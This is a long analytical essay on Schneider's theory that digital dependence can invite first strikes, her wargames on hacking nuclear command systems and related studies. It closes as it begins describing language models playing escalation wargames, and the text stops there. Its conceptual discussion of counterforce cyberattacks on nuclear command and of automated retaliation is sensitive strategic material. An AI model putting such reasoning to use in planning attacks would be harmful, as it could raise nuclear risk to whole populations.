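# Jacquelyn Schneider's wargames and the capability/vulnerability paradox for nuclear command systems

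## The theory: why dependence on digital systems could invite a first strike

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the system of people, sensors, links and procedures that a state uses to detect an attack and to order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. In *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, the political scientists Gartzke and Lindsay (2016) divide it into early-warning sensors in orbit and on the ground, command posts from which national leaders can order a launch, the bombers, missiles and submarines, and the networks that connect them all. If its NC3 fails, a state may be unable to use any of its warheads, even if hundreds are intact.

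That possibility matters because nuclear deterrence rests on retaliation. A state has a second strike if it can absorb a nuclear attack and still hit back with nuclear weapons. When both sides in a crisis have one, neither expects to gain by attacking. A state has an incentive to strike first when it expects to be worse off if it waits than if it attacks now. Strategic stability has many definitions, but here it means that no state has such an incentive to use nuclear weapons first. Counterforce attacks aim to destroy or disable an adversary's nuclear forces. NC3 is an attractive target for such attacks because disabling it could make many weapons unusable at once.

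Jacquelyn Schneider, a political scientist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, has studied whether digital technology makes crises more dangerous for about a decade. She spent six years as an Air Force officer in South Korea and Japan and later taught at the US Naval War College. She introduced her theory of the capability/vulnerability paradox in *Digitally-Enabled Warfare* (2016), a report for a Washington think tank, before running most of her experiments. According to this theory, technology that makes a military stronger can also make a first strike more attractive once the military depends on it.

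### From advantage to dependence

Schneider's simplest illustration is an air-defense radar. The crew of an old analog set must read a difficult scope, and headquarters can pass them only a few instructions. A digital upgrade gives them a clear display, receives targets from other sensors and tracks more of them at once. For one Soviet-designed missile system, the SA-3, Schneider cites an advertised kill probability of 0.5 in the analog version and 0.72 to 0.99 in the digital one. But the upgrade also adds network connections, software and hardware from outside suppliers, and each may contain a vulnerability, meaning a flaw that an intruder could use with a matching capability, called an exploit. Crews who have only known the automated display may also lack the skill to notice when it shows false information. In 2007, Syria's fairly competent air defenses did not react when Israeli aircraft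 entered the country's airspace, and later reports suggested that a cyberattack may have shut the defenses down.

A state can own digital equipment without depending on it, provided its forces can still fight well when the network fails. Schneider calls militaries like those of Cuba and Zimbabwe digitally independent because they fight with older technology, which makes them less effective but gives an enemy little to hack. Japan and South Korea are digitally enabled, meaning they use networks to fight better but keep a working alternative. For example, a radar station that loses its outside targeting data can fall back on its own sensor. A digitally dependent state has given up that alternative. Schneider's short essay for The National Interest, *America's Digital Dependency and the Capability/Vulnerability Paradox*, defines such a state by its lack of any analog or hard-copy process to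 use when the digital one fails.

In 2016 Schneider thought that few states, if any, had become fully dependent on digital systems, though the United States, Britain and increasingly China were moving in that direction. Her American examples include the Air Force centers that process intelligence from many aircraft in near real time. Without these centers, aircraft would have to land and upload their data at bases that lack the equipment to handle it, so the centers are excellent targets for bombing or hacking. Another example is the maintenance software of the F-35 fighter, which Navy testers entered undetected.

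Schneider thinks a military cannot have the capability of digital systems without the vulnerability, because she assumes that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace and that each new networked system adds more to defend than defenders can protect. In her grid of capability against vulnerability, she marks high capability with low vulnerability as impossible with current technology. The most stable box is for enabled states, which have middling capability and low vulnerability. If defense caught up with offense, a state could depend on its networks and be reasonably safe, and the paradox would be much weaker.

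### Two reasons to move first

Suppose a state that depends on digital networks faces a weaker adversary in a crisis. The adversary cannot win a long fight against an intact networked force, so its best chance is to cripple the networks at the outset. The stronger state can see this coming. It would normally have no need to hurry, but it cannot fight properly without its networks, so it too has a reason to strike first, to destroy the adversary's means of attacking them.

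The two incentives that Schneider pairs rest on different beliefs. The adversary needs only to think that its exploit would work. The dependent state must fear that the exploit would work and also believe that striking first would remove the danger, which is a much harder condition to meet. A state can bomb a missile launcher that threatens its satellites or data centers, but a first strike cannot easily remove an intrusion that the state has not found. The dependent state's incentive is therefore more convincing for physical attacks on digital systems than for hacking, where it is the weaker of the two.

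A state worried about its dependence on digital systems can also prepare for their disruption instead of attacking first. Schneider recommends equipment with manual modes, practice in fighting without the network, and campaign plans that do not need every digital system to work. She acknowledges that backups cost money and that manual drills take time away from practice with better tools.

### Oil, conscripts and the cloud

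*The Information Revolution and International Stability* (Schneider 2018), a doctoral dissertation made up of three articles, widened the argument from digital weapons to military revolutions, the large changes in technology and organization that transform how states fight. Schneider published the article on the paradox in a journal in 2019. In that article, the danger depends on how dependent the new capability leaves a military and how well adversaries can exploit the vulnerability that comes with it. The danger should be concentrated where both are high. A military can tolerate dependence on a system that no adversary can reach, and it has no need to panic over an exposed system that it can do without.

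Schneider had already used oil as an example in 2016. The combustion engine gave armies tanks and aircraft and navies faster ships, but it made them all dependent on fuel. Japan in 1941 was highly dependent because its navy could not sail without oil, most of which it had to import. That dependence was also highly exploitable because the United States could cut off much of the supply, and did so with an embargo. In Schneider's account, the embargo weighed heavily in Japan's decision to attack Pearl Harbor. Lower dependence or lower exploitability would have eased the pressure to attack. Japan could have waited if it had had its own oil wells, or many suppliers who would never act together.

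The comparison with Japan holds only partly, however. Japan was dependent but also the weaker side, whereas in the 2016 theory the stronger side has the motive to strike before it suffers the loss. The embargo was also public and slow. Japanese leaders watched their reserves fall for months, while a government that discovers an intruder in its networks may have only hours to act.

The 2019 article also draws on the history of gunpowder supply and mass conscription. Judged by the same two variables, both seem to create less incentive for a first strike than dependence on oil. A blockade can reduce an army's gunpowder supply, but seldom all at once. Modern War Institute's *On the Precipice of a New Era of Warfare* ranks the French mass levy of 1793 first among the social changes behind Napoleon's armies. The levy made France dependent on its own population, which no enemy could cut off with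 a first strike.

On this view, computing becomes more dangerous as militaries centralize their data and come to depend on it for everything. The Pentagon was then planning a single large cloud called JEDI, and the case for it was strong. Breaking Defense's *Big Data for Big Wars* (2019) says the Pentagon spent about half a billion dollars a year on roughly five hundred cloud contracts, whose formats and access rules were incompatible. Engineers on Project Maven, which used machine learning to sort reconnaissance video, had to install their software site by site and then travel back to update it. A common cloud would fix these problems, but an enemy who broke into it could do far more harm than one who broke into one of five hundred separate stores.

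But a common cloud also lets administrators send a security patch everywhere at once. Centralization therefore increases dependence but may reduce vulnerability, and the theory has no rule for weighing the two effects. The $10 billion project did not settle the matter, because the Pentagon canceled it in July 2021 after long legal challenges, as CSIS's *The Pentagon Issues Order 66 to Terminate JEDI* recounts, and announced a different cloud program in its place.

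### From war in general to nuclear command

The 2019 article is about the onset of war in general and starts from conventional military dominance, so applying it to NC3 extends its argument. Nuclear command comes up only near the end of the 2016 report, as an example of a system protected by its age. Government auditors had criticized the American system for its floppy disks and antiquated code, and Schneider replied that this old technology made the system harder to hack.

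Some of that protection has since gone. The Pentagon retired its 8-inch floppy disks in 2019, according to StrategyPage's *Information Warfare* (2019). Lindsay's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* (2019) describes NC3 as increasingly digital, for efficiency and reliability. Lindsay writes that adversaries have reasons to penetrate it, for intelligence in peacetime and counterforce in war, but that remote access to such systems is difficult to gain.

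Concern about the fragility of nuclear command systems predates concern about hacking. Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became US secretary of defense, warned in 1987 about the vulnerability of nuclear command. Officials had already reached similar conclusions in private. Gartzke and Lindsay quote a declassified history in which a 1979 Strategic Air Command task group called the American warning and communications systems "fragile". A Pentagon report two years later found that the country could not be sure its leaders would survive a surprise attack and stay connected to their forces. These officials were worried about sabotage, jamming, physical attack and the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion.

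The superpowers lived with this weakness and neither struck first, so vulnerability alone is evidently not enough to cause an attack. The stakes help explain why. An attacker has more to gain when the target is NC3, because it might prevent retaliation altogether, but the consequences of failure grow just as much. A state that fears for its own NC3 faces the same consequences if it fires nuclear weapons first and the other side can still retaliate. It has less drastic options, such as going on nuclear alert, which raises the readiness of its forces without using them, or predelegation, which gives lower commanders authority in advance to launch under stated conditions. Both carry risks of accident or unauthorized use, but neither is a first strike. In the main experiment that Schneider and colleagues later ran, players who learned that their NC3 was vulnerable mostly showed restraint.

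Schneider's argument about conventional forces bears most directly on nuclear war when nuclear and conventional missions share sensors, links or platforms, a condition called entanglement. An adversary who wants only to blind a dependent conventional force might then damage NC3 as well, and the victim could not be certain the damage was unintended.

### An exploit works only while it is secret

Gartzke and Lindsay reach a similar worry through a different argument. They begin by observing that a state can show off its nuclear weapons without making them much less effective, because no defense can reliably stop every missile and a single one that gets through can destroy a city. The Soviet Union could parade its missiles through Red Square and let satellites photograph its submarine bases. This strengthened deterrence, because both sides could form roughly the same estimate of the damage a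 war would do.

An exploit, by contrast, is hard to use as a threat, because its owner would have to describe it to be believed, and the target could then repair the flaw. Gartzke and Lindsay call this the cyber commitment problem. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment program, took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and engineers patched the flaws it used within weeks of its discovery. An exploit against NC3 is therefore more useful for winning a war than for deterring one.

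They then consider a crisis in which each side is trying to make the other back down. The outcome depends on whether an attacker has actually compromised the target's NC3, whether the target notices anything, and whether it can make repairs.

| What the target detects | NC3 is intact | NC3 is compromised |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Deterrence holds | Heightened risk of war |
| A compromise it cannot repair | The adversary can bluff, or the target may feel it must use its weapons or lose them | The adversary can coerce, or the target may feel it must use its weapons or lose them |
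| A compromise it repairs, or thinks it has repaired | Spiral of hostility | Spiral of hostility |

The worst outcome comes when the exploit has worked and the target has not noticed. Neither side will back down, because the attacker knows it has the advantage and the target wrongly believes its deterrent still works. The attacker cannot correct that mistake without giving up its advantage. Gartzke and Lindsay consider the most dangerous pairing to be a strong state facing a weak one, such as the United States and North Korea, because the strong state is likely to succeed and the weak one is unlikely to find out.

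This mechanism differs from Schneider's in the effect it assigns to knowing about a vulnerability. In Schneider's account, a dependent state strikes because it knows it is vulnerable. Gartzke and Lindsay accept that this knowledge can create pressure to use weapons before losing them, but they think it may just as plausibly lead a government to compromise, because it has learned that its position is worse than it had supposed. They consider ignorance the greater danger. An experiment that tells players about a vulnerability can test the effects of awareness, but it cannot reproduce the situation of a government that is unaware.

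An exploit does not always depend on secrecy as much as the model supposes. Gartzke and Lindsay allow that an attacker could reveal one and briefly use it as a threat if it had several ways in, or if repairs would take too long to matter in a crisis. But their example of a Cold War program, CANOPY WING, suggests that an attacker would use an exploit rather than threaten with it. According to documents that an East German intelligence officer obtained, the United States had studied ways of disrupting Soviet command just before an attack. Gartzke and Lindsay doubt that anyone would have planned this without also planning to strike the Soviet weapons, because an adversary that lost command would restore it, expect the worst and close the gap, so the exploit would work only once. They still consider the overall risk of nuclear war very low and hacking's addition to it slight, but they take the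 risk seriously because of what a nuclear war would do.

### Testing the theory against the record

Railways in 1914 are the standard example of a technology that rewards whoever moves first, and the case closely resembles Schneider's paradox. Germany planned to defeat France before Russia could mobilize, which required German trains to move faster. Every government had a reason to mobilize early, and German leaders feared that new Russian and French lines would soon erase their lead. But the historian Gavin, in *Crisis Instability and Preemption*, a chapter of Perkovich and Levite's *Understanding Cyber Conflict* (2017), concludes that railways did not cause the First World War. In the decade before, the same powers had armies that already moved by rail, yet they got through crises over Morocco, Bosnia and the Balkans without a general war. Gavin attributes the war mainly to existing political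 rivalries, though he thinks the hope that new technology would make a war short and decisive made governments more willing to gamble.

Gavin was not writing about Schneider, but the objection also applies to Pearl Harbor. Japan's dependence on oil became urgent because of a dispute over its expansion in Asia, and without that dispute there would have been no embargo. Choosing a case that ended in war also creates a selection problem. Such a case can show how dependence might push a government to attack, but it is weak evidence of how often this happens, because it leaves out the dependent states that stayed at peace. The Arab oil embargo of 1973 hit countries whose armed forces ran on oil, and none of them went to war over it.

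The harder problem is measuring dependence and an adversary's ability to exploit it. A military can estimate its own dependence by switching off its networks in an exercise and seeing what still works, though outsiders rarely learn the result. The adversary's ability to exploit that dependence is much harder to estimate. Any competent intelligence service could count railway lines and rolling stock, as Gavin notes, but cyber capabilities are extraordinarily hard to measure before someone uses them, and the balance between two rivals is harder still. In her radar example, Schneider can quantify the gain in kill probability, but her evidence for the added vulnerability comes from press reports about one night in Syria.

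The theory is hard to disprove if nobody can measure vulnerability in advance, because an analyst can say after a war that dependence and vulnerability were both high, and after a peaceful crisis that one of them must have been low. Leaders in a crisis are no better informed, and they act on what they believe about their own systems and the enemy's. Researchers can't control the real state of a secret network, but they can control what players in a wargame believe by telling them which exploits they hold and which vulnerabilities they have.

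## The main experiment: 115 teams and a hackable nuclear command system

The International Crisis Wargame took this approach. Between 2018 and 2020, 580 people in 115 teams played the leaders of an imaginary country in a nuclear crisis. The teams differed only in what they learned about hacking and NC3. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer write in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023) that they used a game because no database of attacks on NC3 exists and governments keep such capabilities secret. Almost nobody had used data to test the Cold War fear that a vulnerable state would launch first, according to CISAC's *Wargaming War Games* (2019), the abstract of a Stanford seminar about the game.

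### Three rival predictions

One prediction, based on the fear behind Schneider's paradox, is that a state that doubts its own NC3 will fire its weapons early, put its nuclear forces on alert, or predelegate launch authority. If this is right, teams with a vulnerability and no exploit should be the most dangerous, followed by teams with both.

A rival prediction is that doubt makes people cautious. If so, vulnerable teams should use nuclear weapons less than other teams, and vulnerable teams that also hold an exploit should hesitate to use it.

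The remaining prediction is that the danger comes from certainty. A government that trusts its exploit will attack the adversary's NC3 and may follow up with air or naval strikes on the nuclear forces themselves. If this is right, having the exploit should matter most, whether or not the team is also vulnerable. Schneider and colleagues draw on research about overconfidence, including Dominic Johnson's argument that overconfidence evolved because it helped humans survive.

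### How the game worked

Each team had four to six players, who formed the cabinet of Our State and chose roles such as head of state, defense minister and intelligence advisor. The neighboring Other State had a comparable economy, military and nuclear arsenal, so neither side had an advantage outside cyberspace. In scenario 1, Other State stirs up an uprising in the Gray Region, a semi-autonomous part of Our State. It then declares the region its own and threatens to defend it by any means, including nuclear weapons. In scenario 2, Other State has invaded Our State, mobilized its nuclear forces and is considering using them first. Players knew that scenario 2 did not depend on their actions in scenario 1.

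The researchers invented the countries so that officials could play without worrying about revealing secrets and players would not replay a real dispute. In the survey, 59% of players said they had a real country in mind anyway, but they named many different ones.

Players joined teams at random, and each team had an exploit, a vulnerability, both, or neither. Every team received one handout about exploits and another about vulnerabilities, even if it had none. Teams with an exploit read that it had a high probability of success and would cut off Other State's ability to launch nuclear attacks. They also read that nobody knew how long the effect or the access would last, and that Other State might eventually trace the attack. Teams with a vulnerability read a nearly identical description of an exploit that Other State held against them.

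Each team wrote a response plan for each scenario and ticked its chosen actions on a list of sixteen. Players then filled in individual surveys about their reasons. The same three researchers discuss their design choices in more detail in *Wargaming as a Methodology* (2021). The Hoover Institution's *International Crisis Wargame Series* page lists that article alongside the scripts and handouts, which anyone can use to run the game.

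The researchers recruited players wherever they could gather a suitable group. The players included naval officers in Norway and Argentina, nuclear weapons specialists at Sandia National Laboratories, technologists and diplomats at Stanford, and Indian and Pakistani experts in Bangkok. About 71% of the players were American and 73% were men. More than half had at least fifteen years of professional experience, but only 15% called themselves cyber experts and 16% nuclear experts.

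### What the teams did

In scenario 1, most teams relied on diplomacy, sanctions and defensive preparations, and none used nuclear weapons. A third of teams put their nuclear forces on alert, including 41% of those with only an exploit, 38% of those with both an exploit and a vulnerability, and 28% of each group without an exploit. With about thirty teams in a group, chance could easily produce a gap of that size. About 45% of exploit-only teams used their exploit, roughly twice the rate among teams that were also vulnerable, so fear of retaliation in kind may have held some teams back.

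That caution disappeared in scenario 2, which 97 teams played. Air attacks appeared in 85% of the plans and naval attacks in 78%, but only 37% of teams sent troops to invade territory. Nuclear alerts rose to 81%, and about 9% of teams used nuclear weapons.

| What the team had | Teams in scenario 2 | Attacked Other State's NC3 | Used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit and vulnerability | 26 | 92% | 11% |
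| Exploit only | 24 | 82% | 21% |
| Vulnerability only | 23 | Just over 30%, counting both groups without an exploit | 0% |
| Neither | 24 | Just over 30%, counting both groups without an exploit | 0% |

Almost 90% of the teams with an exploit went on nuclear alert, which implies that roughly three-quarters of the others did too. Teams with only a vulnerability went on alert least often, the opposite of what the fear prediction implies.

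### A result that rests on eight teams

The percentages for nuclear use represent very few teams. Based on the group sizes in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, 21% is five of 24 teams and 11% is three of 26, for a total of eight, or 8% of the 97 teams. The published overall figure of 9% would require nine teams, so one is unaccounted for.

Schneider and colleagues report percentages without significance tests, but their counts can be tested. Eight of the 50 teams with an exploit used nuclear weapons, and none of the other 47 did. Under Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, the probability that chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven is about 0.006. If the unexplained ninth team had no exploit, the probability would still be only about 0.03. The link between holding an exploit and using nuclear weapons is therefore unlikely to be due to chance.

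The experiment gives little reason to think that a one-sided cyber advantage leads to more nuclear use than when both sides have exploits. Five of the 24 teams with only an exploit used nuclear weapons, compared with three of the 26 teams with both an exploit and a vulnerability. If two of those five teams had decided against nuclear use, the gap would have almost vanished, and chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 46% of the time.

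The results also give no sign that vulnerability pushed teams toward nuclear use. Three of the 49 vulnerable teams used nuclear weapons, compared with five of the 48 others. But the results don't show that vulnerability restrained anyone either. None of the 24 teams with neither an exploit nor a vulnerability used nuclear weapons, so the teams with only a vulnerability could not have used them less often. There were also only 23 teams in the vulnerability-only group, too few to rule out a rare reaction. If one vulnerable government in eight would fire first, a group that size would still have about a 5% chance of containing no such case.

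### Doubt restrained, but it also loosened control

The evidence that doubt restrained players comes mainly from their own explanations. Among players on vulnerability-only teams, 60% in scenario 1 and 48% in scenario 2 said the vulnerability had restrained their nuclear use. One wondered whether their deterrent "was real". Schneider had expected uncertainty to be the main path to war. On the Texas National Security Review podcast *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability* (2026), she recalled being baffled at first when uncertainty made players anxious and slow instead.

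Some of this restraint came from a belief that the weapons would not work. One player held back because "we didn't think we'd be able to" launch, given Other State's exploit. A real government in that position might reconsider after restoring its links. Many players also opposed nuclear use for reasons unrelated to hacking, so a vulnerability could do little to make the group more restrained. One team removed its head of state from office for wanting to use the arsenal.

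Vulnerable teams still tried to protect their second strike, sometimes by alarming methods. One team with both an exploit and a vulnerability planned to let lower commanders retaliate on their own authority after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on NC3, and to tell Other State about the plan. A team with only the vulnerability wanted to announce that every nuclear site, including submarines, could retaliate automatically if Our State suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war. These teams hoped that Other State would see no point in hacking their NC3 if retaliation did not depend on it.

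The plan makes sense in one respect, because an adversary gains less by cutting links that a launch does not need. But it weakens control over when a launch happens, since a commander who loses contact with the capital may mistake an equipment fault for an attack. Schneider and colleagues say that many teams chose predelegation or automation, but they give no number. Neither choice was on the list of sixteen actions, so the evidence comes from what teams happened to write. It shows that intelligent people think of these measures under pressure, but not how much more often teams with vulnerable command systems do so.

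### An exploit made bolder plans look safe

Players with an exploit most often said they used it to limit Other State's ability to launch a nuclear attack. Many also considered it less escalatory than the alternatives, because it was covert and Other State might never identify the attacker. On this view, disabling an adversary's nuclear command was closer in severity to a special forces raid than to an air strike.

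In scenario 2, however, Schneider and colleagues found that 43 teams explicitly described counterforce in their written plans. Of these, 20 planned only a cyberattack on NC3, 19 planned to combine one with attacks by other means, and four planned counterforce without a cyberattack. None of those four had received an exploit. One exploit-only team intended to disable Other State's NC3, destroy its nuclear weapons with conventional strikes, retake the lost territory and force a surrender. The researchers connect such plans to the cyber commitment problem, because a temporary advantage is of little use unless other forces act before it disappears.

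Schneider and colleagues do not break the 43 plans down by group, so the strength of the effect is unclear. Teams that already wanted to destroy Other State's arsenal would have included an exploit in their plans if they had one. Random assignment rules out the possibility that aggressive teams sought out exploits, but only comparing counterforce rates across the four groups could show how many teams changed their plans because of the exploit.

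None of the three predictions fully captures how fear and confidence combined. Many teams with both an exploit and a vulnerability felt that the vulnerability obliged them to attack. One assumed that its NC3 was already compromised and planned to hack Other State's "to buy time". This resembles the first-strike incentive in Schneider's paradox, except that the first strike is a cyberattack. In scenario 2, teams with both used their exploit at least as often as exploit-only teams did, so the prospect of suffering the same attack no longer deterred them.

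A minority held back. Some wanted to save the exploit for later, and others feared nuclear retaliation. One team decided to leave Other State's command system intact "to avoid unintended effects", presumably because a government cut off from its forces could not order them to stand down.

The most dangerous possibility comes from combining different teams' plans. Many players regarded hacking NC3 as a low-risk way to prevent a nuclear attack, while one team told local commanders to retaliate if anyone successfully attacked its NC3. If a government that held the first view hacked an adversary that had given such orders, it could start a nuclear war.

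### No opponent, no leaders and a very strong exploit

The game could not simulate that collision, because teams had no opponent and no umpire decided what their actions achieved. No team discovered that its exploit had failed or that Other State had mistaken it for the start of a nuclear attack. The game therefore recorded teams' plans rather than their outcomes. Schneider and colleagues warn that alerts and automated launch could lead to accidental nuclear use, but they rely on earlier research about such accidents because none could occur in the game.

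The researchers left out the opponent on purpose. If each team had faced a different adversary, its decisions would have depended on that adversary's moves as well as on the handouts. The researchers worried that a single move would encourage players to ignore later consequences. But teams often wrote conditional plans for Other State's next move, and many that had not used their exploit in scenario 1 said they were saving it. This suggests that players thought ahead, although we can't know from it what they would have done after a real reply.

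The exploit was also much stronger than any that a state is likely to have. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that it would be plausible only against a highly centralized NC3 with very few backups. Schneider argues in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (2026) that attackers would also feel most certain of success against this kind of network. The researchers chose the worst case because earlier studies had found that cyber operations rarely change how people behave. If even this exploit had made no difference, they could have concluded that weaker ones would not matter either.

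This reasoning would have made a null result convincing, but the exploit did have an effect. The experiment therefore shows how a very powerful exploit can affect a team's plans, but not how weak or unreliable an exploit must be before players stop building a campaign around it.

Another objection is that few players had ever made decisions of this kind, and some came because advertisements had mentioned new technologies such as cyber. Schneider and colleagues were looking for broad human reactions, and they report that nuclear and cyber experts were among those who used the exploit. Schneider said in The Record's interview *Wargames director Jackie Schneider* that the two kinds of expert play crises very similarly and differ mainly in the details. This eases the concern about expertise, but experts playing a game do not carry a leader's responsibility.

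Personality may matter more. In *The Biggest Cyber Risk in Ukraine?* (2022), an essay available from the Hoover Institution, Schneider wrote that a minority of players were going to escalate regardless of their capabilities or vulnerabilities. Such players could strongly affect a result that rests on eight teams. Random assignment should spread them across the groups, so they probably did not all land on teams with an exploit. But an exploit may have given a determined player the argument needed to persuade the rest of the cabinet.

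### Confidence or overconfidence?

Schneider and colleagues attribute the bold plans to overconfidence, but players had read that their exploit had a high probability of success, so relying on it was reasonable. The game had no true success rate to compare their belief with, so nobody can say that they trusted the exploit too much.

The researchers argue that players read almost identical claims about both systems and believed the one that favored them. Many vulnerable teams planned to patch the flaw or demonstrate that their NC3 was resilient, although the handout gave them no way to do so. But the claims differed slightly. Teams with an exploit read as a fact that it would probably work, while vulnerable teams read an intelligence report that Other State had an exploit and thought it would probably work. Other State could have been wrong about its own exploit, so a careful reader would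 have given the second claim somewhat less weight. The handout also described the means of repair as "unclear", which does not rule out repair.

Just over 30% of teams without an exploit planned to attack Other State's NC3, even though they had read that they had no access to it, and some made the attack central to their strategy. These teams are the best evidence of unjustified faith in hacking, because they had not been promised that an attack would work. But "Cyber Attack on Nuclear C3" was one of the sixteen actions printed on every team's form. Some teams may have ticked it because it was listed, or assumed that Our State could develop an exploit during the crisis.

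"Confidence" is a safer word than "overconfidence" for what the experiment found. On the Texas National Security Review podcast, Schneider spoke of "certainty and confidence" when she described the effect, and the 2023 article often qualifies the claim of overconfidence with "perhaps" or "potential". The article recommends that future games vary the description of the exploit. If players attacked just as readily when told the chance of success was low, overconfidence would be much harder to dispute.

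## Other games and surveys, with human and AI players

In the International Crisis Wargame, Other State never carried out a cyberattack, so the game recorded how players would use a cyber weapon but not how they would respond to one. Schneider had already studied games at the US Naval War College in which the enemy did carry out cyberattacks.

### Six games without retaliation

*What War Games Tell Us About the Use of Cyber Weapons*, Schneider's guest post for the Council on Foreign Relations, compares six strategic games the college held between 2011 and 2016. Each had 150 to 200 players, all American government experts and senior leaders, who could use any instrument of national power to resolve a crisis. The adversary, the severity of the crisis and the players varied between games.

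In five of the six games, players launched cyberattacks only after they had carried out destructive attacks with conventional weapons. They were more willing to put systems on nuclear alert than to use a cyber weapon, and they worried that a cyberattack could "lead to nuclear war". The adversary carried out large cyberattacks in every game, some with nuclear effects in allied countries, but no team retaliated for them, even though the organizers had told players who was responsible. One player said, "this is cyber—it's different psychologically".

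Six games are too few to show that retaliation is rare. If players retaliated in 40% of games, a set of six would still include no retaliation about 5% of the time.

Different weapons and alternatives may explain why these players were reluctant to attack, while most teams with an exploit in the main experiment used it in scenario 2. The cyber capabilities in the Naval War College games resembled those the United States was developing at the time, whereas the exploit in the main experiment had a high probability of stopping a nuclear attack. Schneider also suggests that American players had little reason to start a cyber contest in which their own country was especially vulnerable, because they could rely on economic punishment or superior conventional forces. Our State had no such superiority. A cyber weapon may embolden players mainly when it seems to solve their most urgent problem and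 they have no better option.

Schneider also suggests that players showed restraint because officials may have extended the taboo on nuclear weapons to cyber weapons, as the command in charge of American nuclear weapons had also overseen cyber operations. That could explain why players didn't attack, but not why they let attacks go unanswered, since nobody expects a government to ignore a nuclear strike. She suggests they didn't respond because a cyberattack is too new and abstract to provoke the instinctive reaction that a bombing does.

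In the sixth game, the leader of the players' side followed a strategy of escalating to dominate, launching early cyberattacks on domestic and military targets and then a large conventional offensive. Some teams with an exploit planned a similar sequence in the main experiment, but here one person's appetite for risk drove the escalation, since players in the other games also had cyber weapons and held them back.

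### Deaths changed the answer

In July 2017 the college asked a different group how much damage would justify a response. *Navy–Private Sector Critical Infrastructure War Game* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2017) describes a two-day game for about 125 people, including company leaders, local emergency managers and federal officials. Players faced 33 cyberattacks a day on 14 sectors, such as energy, finance and water. The effects ranged from lost data to physical damage, deaths and nuclear fallout. The attacker was a fictional state without nuclear weapons on the first day and an extremist group on the second.

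Players agreed that many of the attacks would be extremely expensive. Yet the researchers found no level of economic loss that players regarded as armed conflict or a major national security incident, even when an attack closed the stock markets. Players automatically put any loss of life in that category. *Cyber Attacks on Critical Infrastructure*, Schneider's summary of the game in War on the Rocks, reports that players made almost 50 requests for government help, but only seven were for the Defense Department. Three of the seven asked for retaliation after a major attack on the electric and nuclear sectors.

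Those requests show that restraint has limits, although the people making them would not have had to order a military strike. The game also can't show whether players treat states and extremist groups differently. Players always faced the state first, so they had a day's practice before they faced the extremists, and the two attackers had different aims.

The fictional state wanted to cripple a stronger military by attacking the civilian systems that military relied on. This is the weaker side's incentive in Schneider's paradox. Because the researchers wrote it into the scenario, the game could test how the victim would react but not whether a weaker state would choose such an attack.

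### The same damage by different means

A government might ignore a cyberattack because it does little harm, or because people see hacking as less serious than bombing even when the harm is the same. Hoover Institution (2020) slides call this the debate between effects-based and means-based views of escalation. Schneider and Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, tested the two views in a survey experiment published in 2019.

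Schneider's 2018 slides for the research company NSI describe a design of this kind. Members of the American public read one of nine versions of an attack on a US power plant. Each version paired a means of attack (cyber, conventional or nuclear) with an effect (economic damage, deaths or nuclear fallout). The researchers measured support for retaliatory air strikes. In the published study, Americans were less willing to support retaliation by force after a cyberattack, even when they judged the damage to be comparable. This result favors the means-based view and fits the Naval War College player's remark about psychology.

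Members of the public don't have a president's information or responsibilities, and they answered a single question about an isolated attack. Their answers are better evidence of the political pressure a president would face than of what a cabinet would do. A president who wanted to wait before responding might face less public anger after a cyberattack than after a bombing.

Jensen and Valeriano (2019) reach a similar conclusion in *What do we know about cyber escalation?*, using simulations and surveys to argue that cyber operations offer leaders a way out of escalation. A paper from the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the US government, objects to one kind of evidence for this view, the record of cyber operations between rival states. Rivals can hack each other for years without being in a crisis, so the rarity of war after such hacking is little evidence of what hacking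 does during a crisis. The objection applies less to games, which start players in a crisis.

None of these studies tested a cyberattack on the victim's NC3. After an attack on a power plant, the government can see the damage, and survey respondents were told exactly what it was. A government whose warning or launch system fails may not know how much of the system still works or whether missiles will follow. Public tolerance of a hacked power plant is therefore weak evidence that leaders would tolerate a hacked nuclear command system.

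### A new weapon that players kept under control

Schneider's later games about a possible war over Taiwan tested how players treat another new capability, an AI weapon system. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), which Schneider co-authored, describes a game played by 214 national security experts in 48 teams. Each team advised the US president while Chinese militia boats crowded an American carrier group near the Taiwan Strait. The researchers varied how accurate the AI weapon was and how well its crew had trained. In the second move, the weapon misfired and killed members of the Chinese militia, whatever the team had recommended. China then either sought to escalate or tried to preserve the status quo.

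China's behavior affected the human teams' choices, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no detectable effect. Of these games, this one comes closest to varying a new weapon's reliability, which the main experiment did not do. Teams with the more accurate version did not use it detectably more freely, as they should have if greater confidence in a weapon always made players bolder. But with only 48 teams, the game could have missed a modest effect of accuracy, and it could not test the effect of having the weapon because every team had it.

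In autumn 2025 Hoover ran a Taiwan game in which political staffers and China specialists played senior military leaders advising the Chinese president. Keating (2026), a Vox journalist who took part, describes it in *How AI could make wars go nuclear*.

In the script, the United States announced a package of missiles for Taiwan, China answered with large military exercises, and the United States sent an aircraft carrier. The Chinese naval commander then asked to turn on an AI hub that could coordinate the defenses of every Chinese ship in the area. The hub had reached 95% accuracy in tests. Keating's team agreed to turn it on only if a human gave the final order to fire. A few days later it malfunctioned and killed Americans, and the United States moved toward a formal alliance with Taiwan.

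The malfunction was scripted, so it is not evidence of how often such systems fail. Every group of players chose to keep a human in control of firing, however dangerous the crisis became. Some vulnerable teams in the main experiment wanted to automate retaliation or hand it to local commanders because they feared losing the ability to retaliate at all. Players in the Taiwan game had no comparable reason to give up control.

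### When language models play

Researchers have also used large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, as players. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), again including Schneider, had eight copies of one model run eight fictional countries for 14 turns. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. All five are now several generations old.

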